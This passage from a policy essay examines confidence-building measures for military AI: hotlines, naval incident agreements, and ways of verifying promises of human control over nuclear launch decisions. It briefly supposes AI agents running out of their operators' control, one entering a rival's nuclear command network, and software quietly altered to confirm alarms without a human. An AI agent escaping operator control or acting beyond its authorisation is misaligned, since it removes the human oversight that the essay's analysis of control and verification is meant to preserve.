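But the two sides want very different things from some applications of military AI, and the prospects for reciprocal restraint are better in others. Nuclear launch is the easiest case. China answered the West's 2022 promise of human control with a narrower statement at Lima a little over two years later, a gap similar to that between Nixon's announcement and the 1972 convention. It probably did so because it didn't want machines making launch decisions either.

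Uncontrolled AI agents might be the next area where a rival would answer one-sided restraint. In 1991 Washington and Moscow were wary of each other's weapons, but both feared losing track of them. If Chinese officials are as worried about runaway agents as Bessent seems to be, Washington or Beijing could announce strict rules for its own agents, such as a forced shutdown whenever they lose contact with their operators, and have some hope that the other would copy the rules for its own protection. Cyber commands that prefer to send agents into foreign networks unattended would object.

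A step can also be physical. State A could remove the data link between an AI planning system and the computers that transmit launch orders. Building separate communication lines for nuclear orders would go further, and is closer to destroying a warhead than to issuing a policy. Neither step requires State B to reciprocate.

That matters because B may well do nothing for a long time. In these cases, rivals took eight days, eight weeks, two and a half years or longer to answer, and some never did. Gorbachev's long halt to nuclear testing lasted nineteen months. Several generations of AI models would appear in that time, so a promise about one particular system could be out of date before B had decided how to interpret it. A would do better to promise something about what its systems may do, whichever model runs them, and to choose a rule it could accept even if B never followed it.

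## Do hotlines and rules of conduct work in a crisis?

In a bilateral agreement, two states settle in advance what each will do, so neither has to wait for the other to answer a unilateral gesture. They may still fail to do what they agreed when a crisis comes. From the Cold War to the India–Pakistan fighting of May 2025, rules between navies have a better record than hotlines.

### The Moscow–Washington hotline

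During the Cuban Missile Crisis, diplomatic messages took so long to arrive that Khrushchev broadcast a reply to Kennedy on Radio Moscow. In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a teleprinter link for faster communication. Their *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) routed the cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Each side wrote in its own language, encrypted its messages with coding tapes, and supplied the matching tapes to the other side through their embassies.

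*The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) reports that officials chose text for the hotline because a telephone call could bring emotional outbursts, clumsy phrasing and mistranslation. Officials did not list the events that would justify a message. The hotline memorandum says only that the link is for emergencies, though a president could recognise a military emergency without a definition.

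The hotline's first test was the Six-Day War of June 1967, between Israel, which the United States supported, and Arab states that the Soviet Union had armed. Neither superpower used the line during the three weeks of rising tension before the war. Once the fighting began, Premier Alexei Kosygin and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged 19 messages in six days.

Some hotline messages during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war did what the hotline's designers had hoped. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, apparently in error. American carrier aircraft were about to fly to the scene, and Soviet or Egyptian forces might have mistaken them for an attack. Johnson told Kosygin where the aircraft were going and why, and Kosygin passed the message to Cairo. Johnson had also complained about Soviet press reports that American planes had joined the war, telling Kosygin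 that "you know where our carriers are". Moscow checked with its ships in the Mediterranean, which had seen no American involvement, and Soviet media dropped the charge.

Two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action unless Israel stopped its advance into Syria. Johnson ordered the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, concludes that the hotline made the crisis worse at this point. But the American replies contained no counter-threats, and Israel was ready to stop. Simon and Simon give most of the credit to level-headed American officials. They also describe a drawback of the hotline's speed. Moscow had told a KGB officer to find out over lunch how Washington would react if Soviet forces intervened, but the leaders finished their exchange before he met his American contact.

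Leaders used the hotline in 11 known episodes during the Cold War, and not always to reduce tensions. Henry Kissinger wrote that he used it in 1971 to "keep up the pressure" on Moscow during the India–Pakistan war. Jimmy Carter started six exchanges. Simon and Simon's *Emotion norm violations in small communities* finds that each of the six broke at least one understanding about how leaders should use the hotline, such as keeping it for emergencies, and that Leonid Brezhnev eventually began to reply in the same way.

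By the late 1960s ordinary diplomatic channels were at least as fast as the Moscow-Washington hotline, so speed can't explain why leaders kept using it. Simon and Simon (2020), in *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline*, argue that its value is symbolic. A leader who uses it privately in a crisis invites the other to act, for a few hours, as if the two trusted each other. This is plausible, but they test it on only two crises, in 1967 and 1973, and both ended well. If they are right, a leaders' hotline is most useful when leaders rarely use it, and Carter's use of it in 1977 to push along arms talks was a waste.

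### Risk reduction centres and the 1989 agreement

In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. The centers are staffed around the clock and communicate below the level of heads of government. Much of what they send is routine notifications under arms control agreements. This routine traffic is useful because people who exchange messages regularly know that the line works and what a normal message looks like.

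The United States and Russia added communication lines for cyber incidents in 2013. In 2016 Barack Obama warned Vladimir Putin about Russian interference in the American election, although accounts differ on whether he used the leaders' hotline or the newer cyber channel. Russia denied interfering. The interference was deliberate, so there was no misunderstanding for a message to clear up.

The two countries' top officers signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities in June 1989. It is less well known but closer to the crisis between A and B. It covers four peacetime dangers when the two sides' forces are near each other: straying into the other's territory, using lasers that could injure people or damage equipment, disrupting operations in areas that either side has marked for special caution, and interfering with command and control networks in a way that could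 cause harm.

Under the procedure for the fourth, troops who detect interference may tell the other side that they think it is responsible. The other side checks, and if its own activities are the cause, it must stop them quickly but does not have to explain them. The drafters were thinking of radio jamming between neighbouring forces, so the rule would not cover an AI agent that entered a distant network and only read the traffic. The agreement had not faced a serious test when the Soviet Union collapsed two and a half years later. Still, B's officers could have used this procedure, and the United States and China have nothing like it.

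### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

By the late 1960s, American and Soviet crews were bumping each other's ships, flying low over them and staging mock attacks. In May 1968, a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after several close passes over the carrier USS *Essex*, killing everyone on board the bomber. The United States had proposed talks that spring. The Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, and the two navies' leaders signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

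The main rules, as the Federation of American Scientists summarises them, are practical:

- Ships avoid collisions and do not interfere with the other side's formations.
- A ship that is watching another keeps a safe distance.
- Nobody simulates an attack, launches objects towards the other side's ships or shines lights at their bridges.
- Pilots approach with caution and perform no aerobatics over ships.
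- Ships manoeuvring near each other use accepted international signals.
- Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft.

A protocol in 1973 extended the ban on mock attacks to civilian ships.

The agreement applies on the high seas but not in territorial waters, has no rules for how submerged submarines should behave towards each other, and does not limit spying. It also doesn't say how far "well clear" is. The Soviet negotiators wanted fixed distances, but the Americans refused and left the matter to captains' judgement. An autonomous ship would need a number, or at least a formula, so the designers of an autonomous incidents agreement would have to settle a question that the two navies left open in 1972.

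Under the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement (IncSea), complaints go through naval attachés, and the two navies meet every year to review them. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes how the head of the US Navy, Admiral Thomas Hayward, considered postponing the May 1980 review. In April, four months after Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan, the United States had accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules six times in eight days around the USS *Harlan County*, which was observing a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. Two more incidents followed. A Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that postponing the review would let Moscow claim the United States had breached the agreement, and that the review existed to deal with complaints like these.

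The delegation went to Moscow but turned down the lavish outings. Its hosts kept pointing out that it wasn't the Soviet Navy that had invaded Afghanistan.

### What made the incidents fall

Most accounts repeat the claim that incidents fell from about 100 a year to 40 within two years of the U.S.-Soviet agreement. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, takes this figure from an earlier article, and it is unclear what counted as an incident. He also notes that nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the war of October 1973 without a serious clash.

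The agreement may not be the only reason captains became more careful. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders 2012) lists three reasons why the two governments wanted it: they feared that an incident would escalate, their surveillance operations were becoming more alike, and détente had begun. Any of these could have made captains more careful even without the agreement. For example, as the Soviet fleet spread around the world, it had more to lose if navies were free to harass each other.

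The 1980s help to show whether détente or the agreement reduced the incidents. If détente alone had done so, incidents should have returned to their old level once it ended. The Barents Sea complaints suggest that some did return, but in 1985 the navy secretary, John Lehman, who was expanding the US fleet to confront the Soviet one, said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. In 1983 he had said that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at the annual meeting, "those practices stopped". In return, the Americans changed how their pilots approached Soviet bombers. The agreement seems to have had a real effect of its own, but Lehman gave no numbers, so its size is a matter of judgement.

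The Incidents at Sea Agreement worked less well where the two sides disagreed about where ships were allowed to be. In February 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships off Crimea, in waters that Moscow regarded as its own. Better seamanship could not have resolved that disagreement. The two governments settled most of it the following year by agreeing on an interpretation of the law on passage through territorial waters.

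### The United States and China

Disagreement over where military forces may operate was an exception between Washington and Moscow, but it is the main problem between Washington and Beijing. China objects to American surveillance in its exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from the coast, while the United States regards the zone as international waters. China uses harassment to deter these missions, so a rule that makes encounters safer would weaken the deterrent. Redden and Saunders think that Chinese leaders consider the danger of escalation manageable.

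The United States and China signed a maritime consultation agreement in January 1998. It created regular meetings similar to the US–Soviet reviews, but contained no detailed rules to review at them. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 70 miles from Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the EP-3 made an emergency landing on the island, where China held its crew for 11 days. American officials complained that they had struggled to get anyone in Beijing to answer the telephone. The two militaries then suspended most contacts for more than a year, although in September 2001 officials discussed the collision under the 1998 agreement.

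The two governments agreed the missing rules for ships in a memorandum of November 2014 and added rules for aircraft in 2015, but neither set is legally binding. In September 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the USS *Decatur* in the South China Sea. *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?*, a commentary published afterwards in Eurasia Review, called for a binding agreement to replace "ambiguous and voluntary" understandings. A treaty might help a little, but the lack of legal force has not been the main problem. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. American officials reported a decline after Biden and Xi agreed that November to restore military contacts, although the rules had stayed the same throughout.

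Redden and Saunders hoped in 2012 that China might change its view over 10 to 15 years as its navy began to operate further from home. China's navy has since become the world's largest by number of ships, yet the intercepts still reached that peak. This suggests that a shared interest in free movement can lag behind naval growth.

Beijing has also cancelled meetings as a sanction. In August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, it called off the maritime consultations and two other kinds of defence talks because it thought that continuing them would look like accepting the visit. Cifrino had persuaded the Pentagon not to take the same step in 1980.

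After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon on 4 February 2023, US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his Chinese counterpart. China's defence ministry later said it had refused the call because the United States had not created the right atmosphere. China maintained that the balloon was a civilian airship blown off course, while Washington said it was for surveillance. Biden later claimed that Xi had not known where it was. If Biden was right, an uncrewed craft had caused a crisis that Xi himself could not explain, and Austin might have learned very little even if China had taken his call.

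### India and Pakistan

A hotline has linked the Indian and Pakistani armies' directors general of military operations since the war of 1971, and their offices normally speak every week. The foreign ministries agreed on a separate line in 2004. In February 2021 the two directors general used their hotline to recommit to a ceasefire in Kashmir. India had counted more than 5,000 violations in 2020, but after the recommitment the shooting almost stopped. Reports of secret talks between senior officials suggest that the decision was made above the two officers, who then carried it out.

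On 9 March 2022 an unarmed Indian BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile, flew into Pakistan and crashed near Mian Channu. It spent less than four minutes in Pakistani airspace and killed no one. India said nothing until 11 March, a day after Pakistan's military had publicly described the incident, and then blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. Pakistan asked why India had not told it immediately. The two countries had agreed in 2007 to notify each other of accidents involving nuclear weapons, but India treats the BrahMos as a conventional missile. In August 2022 the Indian air force dismissed three officers for not following procedure.

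The officers in Pakistan who watched the missile could not have known it carried no warhead. They had reasons for patience, since there was only one missile and the ceasefire was holding. They would have had fewer reasons in May 2025. On 7 May India struck targets in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir in response to a massacre of tourists, and the two sides exchanged missiles and large numbers of drones for four days. India's director general, Rajiv Ghai, said he had tried to explain the first strikes to his Pakistani counterpart, who rebuffed him.

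On the afternoon of 10 May the Pakistani officer called. The two men agreed to stop all firing at five o'clock Indian time, less than an hour and a half later, and after some further violations that night the ceasefire largely held. Donald Trump said that American mediation had produced it, Pakistan thanked him, and India insisted that the two armies had settled it directly. In either case, the hotline let two officers who had authority to stop the fighting agree on a time, which is harder than it sounds when thousands of soldiers have to receive the order, but it did not persuade anyone to stop. Miller notes that the economist Thomas Schelling, one of the first to propose the Moscow–Washington hotline, thought ending a war might be the most important use of such links.

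### What separated success from failure

| Episode | Who had the job of talking | What each side wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS *Liberty*, 8 June 1967 | Leaders | Both wanted to stay out of the war | Johnson explained the flights, and nobody misread them |
| Naval review, May 1980 | Navies | Both wanted safe seas, despite Afghanistan | The meeting went ahead |
| EP-3 collision, April 2001 | Diplomats | China wanted the flights to end | Eleven days of detention and a long break in contacts |
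| Indian missile, March 2022 | Armies | Neither wanted a fight | India kept silent for two days |
| Balloon, February 2023 | Defence ministers | China wanted to show displeasure | China refused the call |
| India–Pakistan fighting, 7 May 2025 | Armies | India wanted to explain, Pakistan to retaliate | Pakistan rebuffed the approach |
| The same fighting, 10 May 2025 | Armies | Both were ready to stop | A ceasefire within hours |

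A shared wish to avoid an incident explains most of the cases in the table. This partly supports the sceptics, because the hotlines worked when governments already wanted the same thing. Even then, governments had to send messages to get Johnson's aircraft safely to the *Liberty* and to have two armies stop firing at the same minute.

It also helped that naval officers on both sides ran the 1972 agreement. They knew what a dangerous manoeuvre looked like and could be at risk themselves if the rules failed. Because they could treat a complaint as a matter of seamanship, they could meet even when their governments were barely speaking. China's military has less freedom to hold such meetings when political relations are poor.

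India's failure to call Pakistan after its accidental missile launch is harder to explain. The two armies had a hotline and used it routinely, and neither wanted a war. One difference is that the annual naval reviews mostly dealt with complaints about the other side, whereas India would have had to report its own mistake before anyone accused it, and probably before it knew what had gone wrong. Embarrassment seems to strongly discourage such calls, even though it is a poor reason to risk a war between nuclear powers.

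### What carries over to AI

Navies could add a rule for autonomous ships to their existing practices. CNAS points out that other countries can observe how a drone behaves, so officers could discuss a drone's sudden turn at a yearly review much as they discuss a captain's, though they would need to bring an engineer. There could also be more incidents to discuss, because pilots may take risks around a drone that they would not take around a crew. In March 2023, while the 1972 agreement was still in force, a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea and then hit its propeller. The two countries' defence ministers spoke the next day.

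Rules of conduct are much harder to apply to AI agents in military networks than to ships. The people who run these agents have no shared tradition like seamanship, face no common physical danger with their rivals, and depend on secrecy. An American and a Chinese cyber commander might both want to keep stray agents away from nuclear command systems, but they have no annual meeting where they could raise complaints with each other.

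**Speed.** On 10 June 1967, Johnson and Kosygin exchanged six messages in a little over three hours, about one every half hour. B's officers had ten minutes. Faster equipment would not have helped much in 1967, since on 6 June Moscow took about ten hours to send a message after the Politburo had already decided on its content. Governments could let software answer other software, but the two systems could then misinterpret each other's messages before anyone noticed.

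The 1972 agreement offers a better model, because ships' crews signalled to each other on the spot and officers argued about the encounter later. Autonomous craft could exchange simple signals in seconds. An AI agent could in principle carry a mark identifying its owner, but the mark would expose an agent on a secret mission. CNAS describes a similar failure in the First World War, when submarine crews broke the old rules on stopping merchant ships because following them meant surfacing and risking attack. A signalling rule for AI agents would probably hold only for uses that don't depend on secrecy, such as defending a state's own networks.

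The Indian case suggests that a government will wait for an explanation before it admits anything, and with AI the explanation may take weeks. In its first message, the government should therefore say what it is about to do, which it can know at once. Johnson told Kosygin where his aircraft were flying before he knew exactly what had happened to the *Liberty*. Similarly, State A could tell State B that it was disconnecting a particular server and revoking its operators' access, even if it did not yet know how its AI agent had got into B's network.

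Software can now convincingly imitate a leader's voice and face, so the old preference for text hotlines looks wiser than it did when video seemed the obvious upgrade. The coding tapes that embassies delivered in 1963 gave further protection against forged messages, because a forger would have needed the physical tape. Modern hotlines could use keys that officials hand over in person, on equipment kept separate from networks an intruder might reach. They would also need regular test messages, so that a duty officer who receives a strange message can compare it with earlier ones.

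**False messages.** Secure keys can verify who sent a message but not whether it is true. Simon and Simon suspect that Kosygin's first message in 1967 was partly a diversion, which the Soviet leadership had drafted before the war to gain time. Even a hostile A could call the intrusion an accident, so B would learn almost nothing from the claim alone.

B could ask A for something it can observe, such as making the agent stop at a specified minute. Johnson similarly told Kosygin to check where the American carriers were. If the agent stopped, B would know that A could control it and that B's links to the missiles were probably safe for the moment. B still wouldn't know whether A had sent the agent there on purpose, or whether a second agent was waiting.

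## Can promises about military AI be checked?

Because A's agent is in B's own network, B can tell whether it has stopped. But most promises about military AI concern software on one side's own computers, where the other side can't look. During the Cold War, each superpower could use its own satellites, sensors and intelligence, known as national technical means, to count the other's missile silos, because a silo takes months to build and stays where it is. Satellites can't photograph software, and a technician can replace it in minutes.

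A requirement for human approval is especially hard to check. Suppose A's warning software raises an alarm and waits for an officer to press "confirm" before it alerts the leadership. A programmer then adds a line that makes the software confirm the alarm itself if the officer hasn't responded within sixty seconds. The radars, the screens and the officer's desk look the same as before, so a foreign visitor could spend all day in the room without noticing the change.

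Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument exists for AI. Researchers are learning to trace how a neural network reaches its answers, but Fujimoto and Benz think these methods don't yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

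Dodge and Hochberg argue in an article for the National Institute for Public Policy that applying arms control's counting and capping to a general-purpose technology is a category error. That is a good argument against a treaty that caps AI, but B only needs to know how A uses a few particular systems, which doesn't require counting A's software.

### What else inspectors would see

A could let B's experts inspect those systems. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why states seldom agree to such inspections. B must learn enough to catch A cheating, but not so much that B could attack A more successfully. Sometimes no amount of access meets both conditions, and then the two sides can't make a deal even if both would be better off with one.

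Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships without inspections, because spies could watch a battleship under construction for years. They failed to limit armies and air forces. Governments could quickly turn civilian aircraft and factories to military use, so only inspectors could have checked compliance, and Britain did not want inspectors. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspectors might discover that its stocks of some war materials had fallen to a "dangerously low level".

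Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces. The office that hid the programmes also ran his personal security, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams, so inspections could have exposed how he was protected. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. A state that refuses to open its warning centre may likewise be hiding only its weaknesses.

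In the 1980s, the United States demanded "anytime anywhere" inspections in negotiations with the Soviet Union, then realised that it could not accept such visits itself. The two sides settled on close inspection of a single missile factory, where a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

The problem would be severe for an AI early-warning system. B would want to know how often A's software mistakes something harmless for a missile, and what an officer must do before an alarm reaches the leadership. To verify this, B's experts would have to see the sensor data, the alarm threshold and the test results. From these, they could also learn which flight paths the software detects late. A summary, such as the false-alarm rate, would be of little use to an attacker, but A might have invented the figure. No equivalent of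 the factory sensor exists that could confirm that an officer can stop an alarm without revealing anything about how the software detects missiles.

The trade-off is slightly milder because B has some interest in A's warning system working well. A chapter in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that the United States and China would each, on balance, prefer the other to have robust nuclear security. But A still has to plan for a time when B would prefer that A's warning system not work.

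### The dead zone

Some technologies are much harder to inspect than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 weapons technologies by how easily an outsider can tell their military uses from civilian ones and how widely armed forces and industry use them. Wide use is a problem because inspectors will see much more than they came to check.

Vaynman and Volpe put AI, along with cyber weapons, in a "dead zone" of technologies that are both hard to recognise as weapons and widely used. Almost every attempt at arms control in this zone has failed. Long-range missiles are comparatively easy to limit because they are distinctive and have few uses. Warships are central to a navy but easy to recognise. A civilian nuclear programme can hide a military one, but governments could accept inspectors because a reactor reveals little about the rest of their forces. In a later chapter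 for the Perry World House volume, Vaynman and Volpe add that a state with AI might convert civilian systems to military use in hours instead of months.

A warning system only partly fits this theory. No country runs a civilian missile-warning centre, so B would easily recognise A's as military. But B can't tell whether the centre's software advises an officer or decides for him.

According to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, the Pentagon plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems. An inspector examining nuclear warning systems might then also learn how the United States would fight a conventional war. A state that kept nuclear warning on separate equipment would be safer from intruders and would risk less by showing that equipment to a rival.

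### What "human control" leaves open

Both sides have to know what a promise forbids before anyone can check it. The phrase that Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima, "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", refers to one decision, but AI could do some of the work before, during and after it.

| Function | What AI could do | Does the phrase cover it? | How a state could comply and still depend on the machine |
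|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Judge which sensor readings are missiles | No | Officers pass on every alarm without checking it |
| Analysis | Estimate who is attacking, and why | No | The leader sees only the software's conclusion |
| Planning | Choose targets and rank the options | No | The list has no option to wait |
| Authorisation | Recommend the order, or issue it | Yes, though it sets no standard for the human's part | The leader approves in seconds, or months in advance |
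| Transmission | Check codes and carry the order to the crews | Unclear | Software sends the order before anyone can recall it |

Two governments could promise that a human will decide how to respond to a suspected attack, and both could truthfully claim to have kept that promise even if their presidents had very different chances to weigh the evidence. One president might hear from radar and satellite crews that work separately, question both, and have fifteen minutes to choose a response or do nothing. In the other country, software might combine the readings, name the attacker and display one recommended strike with a ninety-second countdown, and the president might press a key.

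The phrase also leaves open when the human decides. In peacetime, a leader could sign a standing order for a system to launch if it detects nuclear explosions at home and loses contact with the capital. The leader would have made the decision, but a machine might carry it out months later. Another government might count a launch as a human decision if an officer could have cancelled it. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* distinguishes a human "in the loop", whose approval the weapon needs, from one "on the loop", who can only stop it. The nuclear powers have not agreed on definitions.

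Russia, China and the United States describe the human role in nuclear weapons differently. Russia told the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgement plays a "decisive role" in the field of nuclear weapons. China wrote in November 2025 that humans must take "ultimate responsibility", but a commander can be responsible for a system without operating it. In May 2026 the Trump administration renewed the American promise to keep a human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions, which covers the process from warning to the transmission of orders.

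Even that wording is vague. The United States, Britain and France limited their joint 2022 version of the promise to "critical" actions. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) notes that states have yet to explain which actions those are. It adds that in China, "nuclear command, control and communications" refers mainly to software and applications, while the American definition covers the whole infrastructure for watching, planning, deciding and directing forces.

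Some governments without nuclear weapons object to the phrase altogether, because it could seem to legitimize nuclear use as long as a human orders it. According to Su and colleagues, that objection led the United States to leave the sentence out of its 2023 Political Declaration.

A better promise would set a minimum requirement for each function. Participants in the Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* wanted a second source of information for comparison where AI helps to detect threats. A state could also specify how many minutes the leader has to decide and promise that the list of options always includes waiting. B still couldn't look inside A's warning centre, but officials in A who wanted to weaken the rule would have to break it rather than reinterpret it.

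### Partial remedies

The roundtable's participants did not think robust verification practical in the short term. Several methods could still establish something smaller.

| Remedy | What it would show | What it would reveal | States needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules about outward behaviour | Whether a craft or an agent did something forbidden | Almost nothing new | One to announce a rule, two to agree on it |
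| Markings on autonomous craft | Which craft may be acting without an operator | Where those craft are | One to begin, many for a common signal |
| Exchange of testing procedures | What a state claims to test for | Some of its methods and worries | One to publish, two to exchange |
| Demonstrative verification | That a physical fact was true on a given day | Whatever the state chooses to show | One |
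| Chips that report their own use | What certain chips have computed | Little if the design works, a lot if it fails | At least two, plus the countries that make the chips |

**Outward behaviour.** Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states deal with dead-zone technologies by managing behaviour instead of capabilities. A ship's captain can see whether a drone kept its distance without inspecting its source code. Likewise, if state A promises to keep its AI agents out of state B's nuclear networks, B can search those networks itself. B may miss an agent or be unable to tell whose it is, but A never has to admit an inspector. The drawback, which Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge, is that a state can respond only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable when a drone comes too close to a ship, but it makes the approach useless for a rule about who may launch a nuclear weapon.

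The lights and radio signals that CNAS has considered for uncrewed ships would prove very little about whether a ship is operating autonomously. A navy could switch the signal off before a secret mission, or put it on a remotely piloted craft and blame the software for an aggressive turn. The markings are still worth having because most encounters involve no deception, and because a patrol aircraft's photograph of a craft without its signal would give the other side something specific to complain about.

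Governments could also make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos at remote sites and kept the space rockets above ground. They did this to protect the missiles and to lift heavier payloads, but it also let satellites tell the two apart. In their chapter for Perry World House, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments could separate military AI in a similar way, by running it on distinct hardware and isolated networks. Outsiders could then identify the separate building, but not what the software inside it does. Armed forces that buy commercial models are instead making military and civilian AI harder to tell apart.

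**Testing procedures.** When a state publishes its testing procedures, a rival learns what the state intends to do but has to trust that it will follow through. Two governments could also write a set of simulated false alarms together, including one like the alarm caused by sunlit clouds in 1983, and each run them on its own software without sharing the results. This would prove almost nothing to the other side, but engineers in both countries might discover failures they hadn't thought of. Su and colleagues propose something similar, a common framework for assessing AI risks, and compare it to past cooperation on the coded locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without permission.

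**Demonstrative verification.** States sometimes convince each other without a treaty or a formal inspection. *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025) observes that outsiders can be certain the United States removed nuclear weapons from its surface ships after 1991, because anyone can follow its military planning and purchases. They are less certain about Russia, which is more secretive. France dismantled the plants that had made material for its bombs and invited observers to watch.

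Patton and Podvig want a state to announce a precise obligation, publish the procedure by which it will show that it has complied, and then carry out that procedure whether or not a rival takes part. Publishing the procedure beforehand is meant to answer the usual complaint about voluntary openness, that the state picks what to show.

One of their examples is a limit on deployed missiles. The state makes an encrypted declaration about its silos, a random number from a public source selects one that is supposed to be empty, and the state opens it for satellites to photograph. The random choice is important. Suppose the state claims that 50 silos are empty but 10 of them hold missiles. One draw has a 20 percent chance of exposing the lie, and five draws, each from all 50, raise the chance to 67 percent:

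1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

A could use the same method for a drill. It would encrypt and publish a hundred simulated alarms, let a public random number pick one, and broadcast its crew rejecting that alarm. This would show that a human at that desk could refuse an alarm that day, but not that A was still running the same software a week later. An empty silo is better evidence, because refilling it takes heavy equipment that a satellite may see.

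A state that wants to reassure a rival about its software may therefore do better to demonstrate something physical. Patton and Podvig also suggest placing barriers outside warhead stores, along with metal reflectors visible to radar satellites, so that outsiders could tell if weapons had left. They were not writing about AI, but if a state's warheads are behind such a barrier, its warning software can't fire them within ten minutes, whatever the code allows. The United States and Russia would not accept this for the missiles they keep ready to launch. India may also be moving away from storing warheads separately. Su and colleagues describe how it has begun storing some missiles in canisters that allow crews to fit the warheads in advance.

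The most ambitious proposals would build verification into the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a tamper-resistant processor, attached to an AI chip, that could confirm facts about what the chip has done without disclosing the data. Two rival blocs could each supply one such processor and require the outputs to match, so that neither would have to trust the other's design.

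Aarne and Petrie call the military version of this idea "quite speculative". It is unclear how to turn a promise about human approval into a rule that a chip could check, or how to prevent a state from swapping in an unrestricted chip in wartime. A state could also stop reporting at any time. They think such an arrangement might still hold if both sides wanted it and each could respond to a breach in kind.

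Proofs also take time to produce. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites an experiment in which a single graphics processor needed 803 seconds to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters, which is tiny by today's standards. B's officers had only about 600 seconds to act. Faster hardware will help, and two governments could examine such proofs at a yearly meeting, but the proofs would be little use during an alarm.

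Most of these proposals concern the huge data centres that train the most advanced models, which need scarce chips and a great deal of electricity. Perry World House considers checks feasible for those systems but not for the mass of smaller ones. Checks on data centres would miss the line of code that lets an alarm confirm itself, because it would run on an old laptop.

Better verification tools may not bring agreement closer. In 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to police a ban on underground nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that seismologists set neither number. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept. The treaty signed that summer did not cover underground tests.

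Daley expects AI to make such disputes worse. The tools that find a violation in a state's data can also extract secrets from it, so the inspected state will hand over less. That leaves more doubt about its compliance, which opponents of the agreement can use to demand stricter inspection. He proposes letting the inspected state verify what the inspecting state collected and kept, though he admits that this may not work against a determined government.

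### When a promise needs little proof

All of this would be fatal to CBMs if every promise needed proof. But Coe and Vaynman find that states can do without inspectors when the temptation to cheat is low compared with their chance of discovering it by themselves. In a much simplified form of their model, A keeps its word if:

chance of being caught × what A loses if the deal ends ≥ what A gains by cheating

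Suppose the deal is worth 10 units to A. If cheating would gain A 6 units, B needs a 60 percent chance of catching it, which is probably not achievable for software. If cheating would gain A half a unit, a 5 percent chance is enough, and the risk of a leak or a defector might provide that. If cheating would leave A worse off, B doesn't need to be able to detect it.

Russia has a moratorium on producing uranium for weapons. Patton and Podvig note that it still runs the enrichment plants that once made the material, but others have good reason to believe it has stopped making it, because it already has a large stock.

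A promise to properly test warning software belongs in the last group, since a state that secretly skipped the tests would mainly endanger itself. A promise that a human will order any nuclear launch probably comes close to that group in peacetime. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in December 2024 that replacing a human in that decision was "currently impractical". If he meant it, Russia would gain nothing by cheating for now. But a state preparing for war could gain a great deal by breaking a promise to keep AI agents out of a rival's nuclear networks. The rival would be unwise to rely on that promise without watching its own networks closely.

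The gain from cheating can also change faster than a rival can reassess it. A leader who starts to fear that an enemy first strike will kill him has a new reason to let software launch his country's missiles, and his engineers may be able to make the change in an afternoon. A rival that didn't need proof of a promise in peacetime could badly need it in a crisis, when nobody has time to provide it.

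A state can also break its promise unintentionally. If the software is right a thousand times in a row, officers may stop checking it, and A's leaders could still sincerely declare that humans are in control. B's inspectors would probably miss this, but A could detect it by adding false alarms to ordinary shifts and seeing which officers question them. The United States has already carried out a fail-safe review of its nuclear forces, and Su and colleagues recommend that any future review cover AI failures.

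## How many nuclear powers have to take part?

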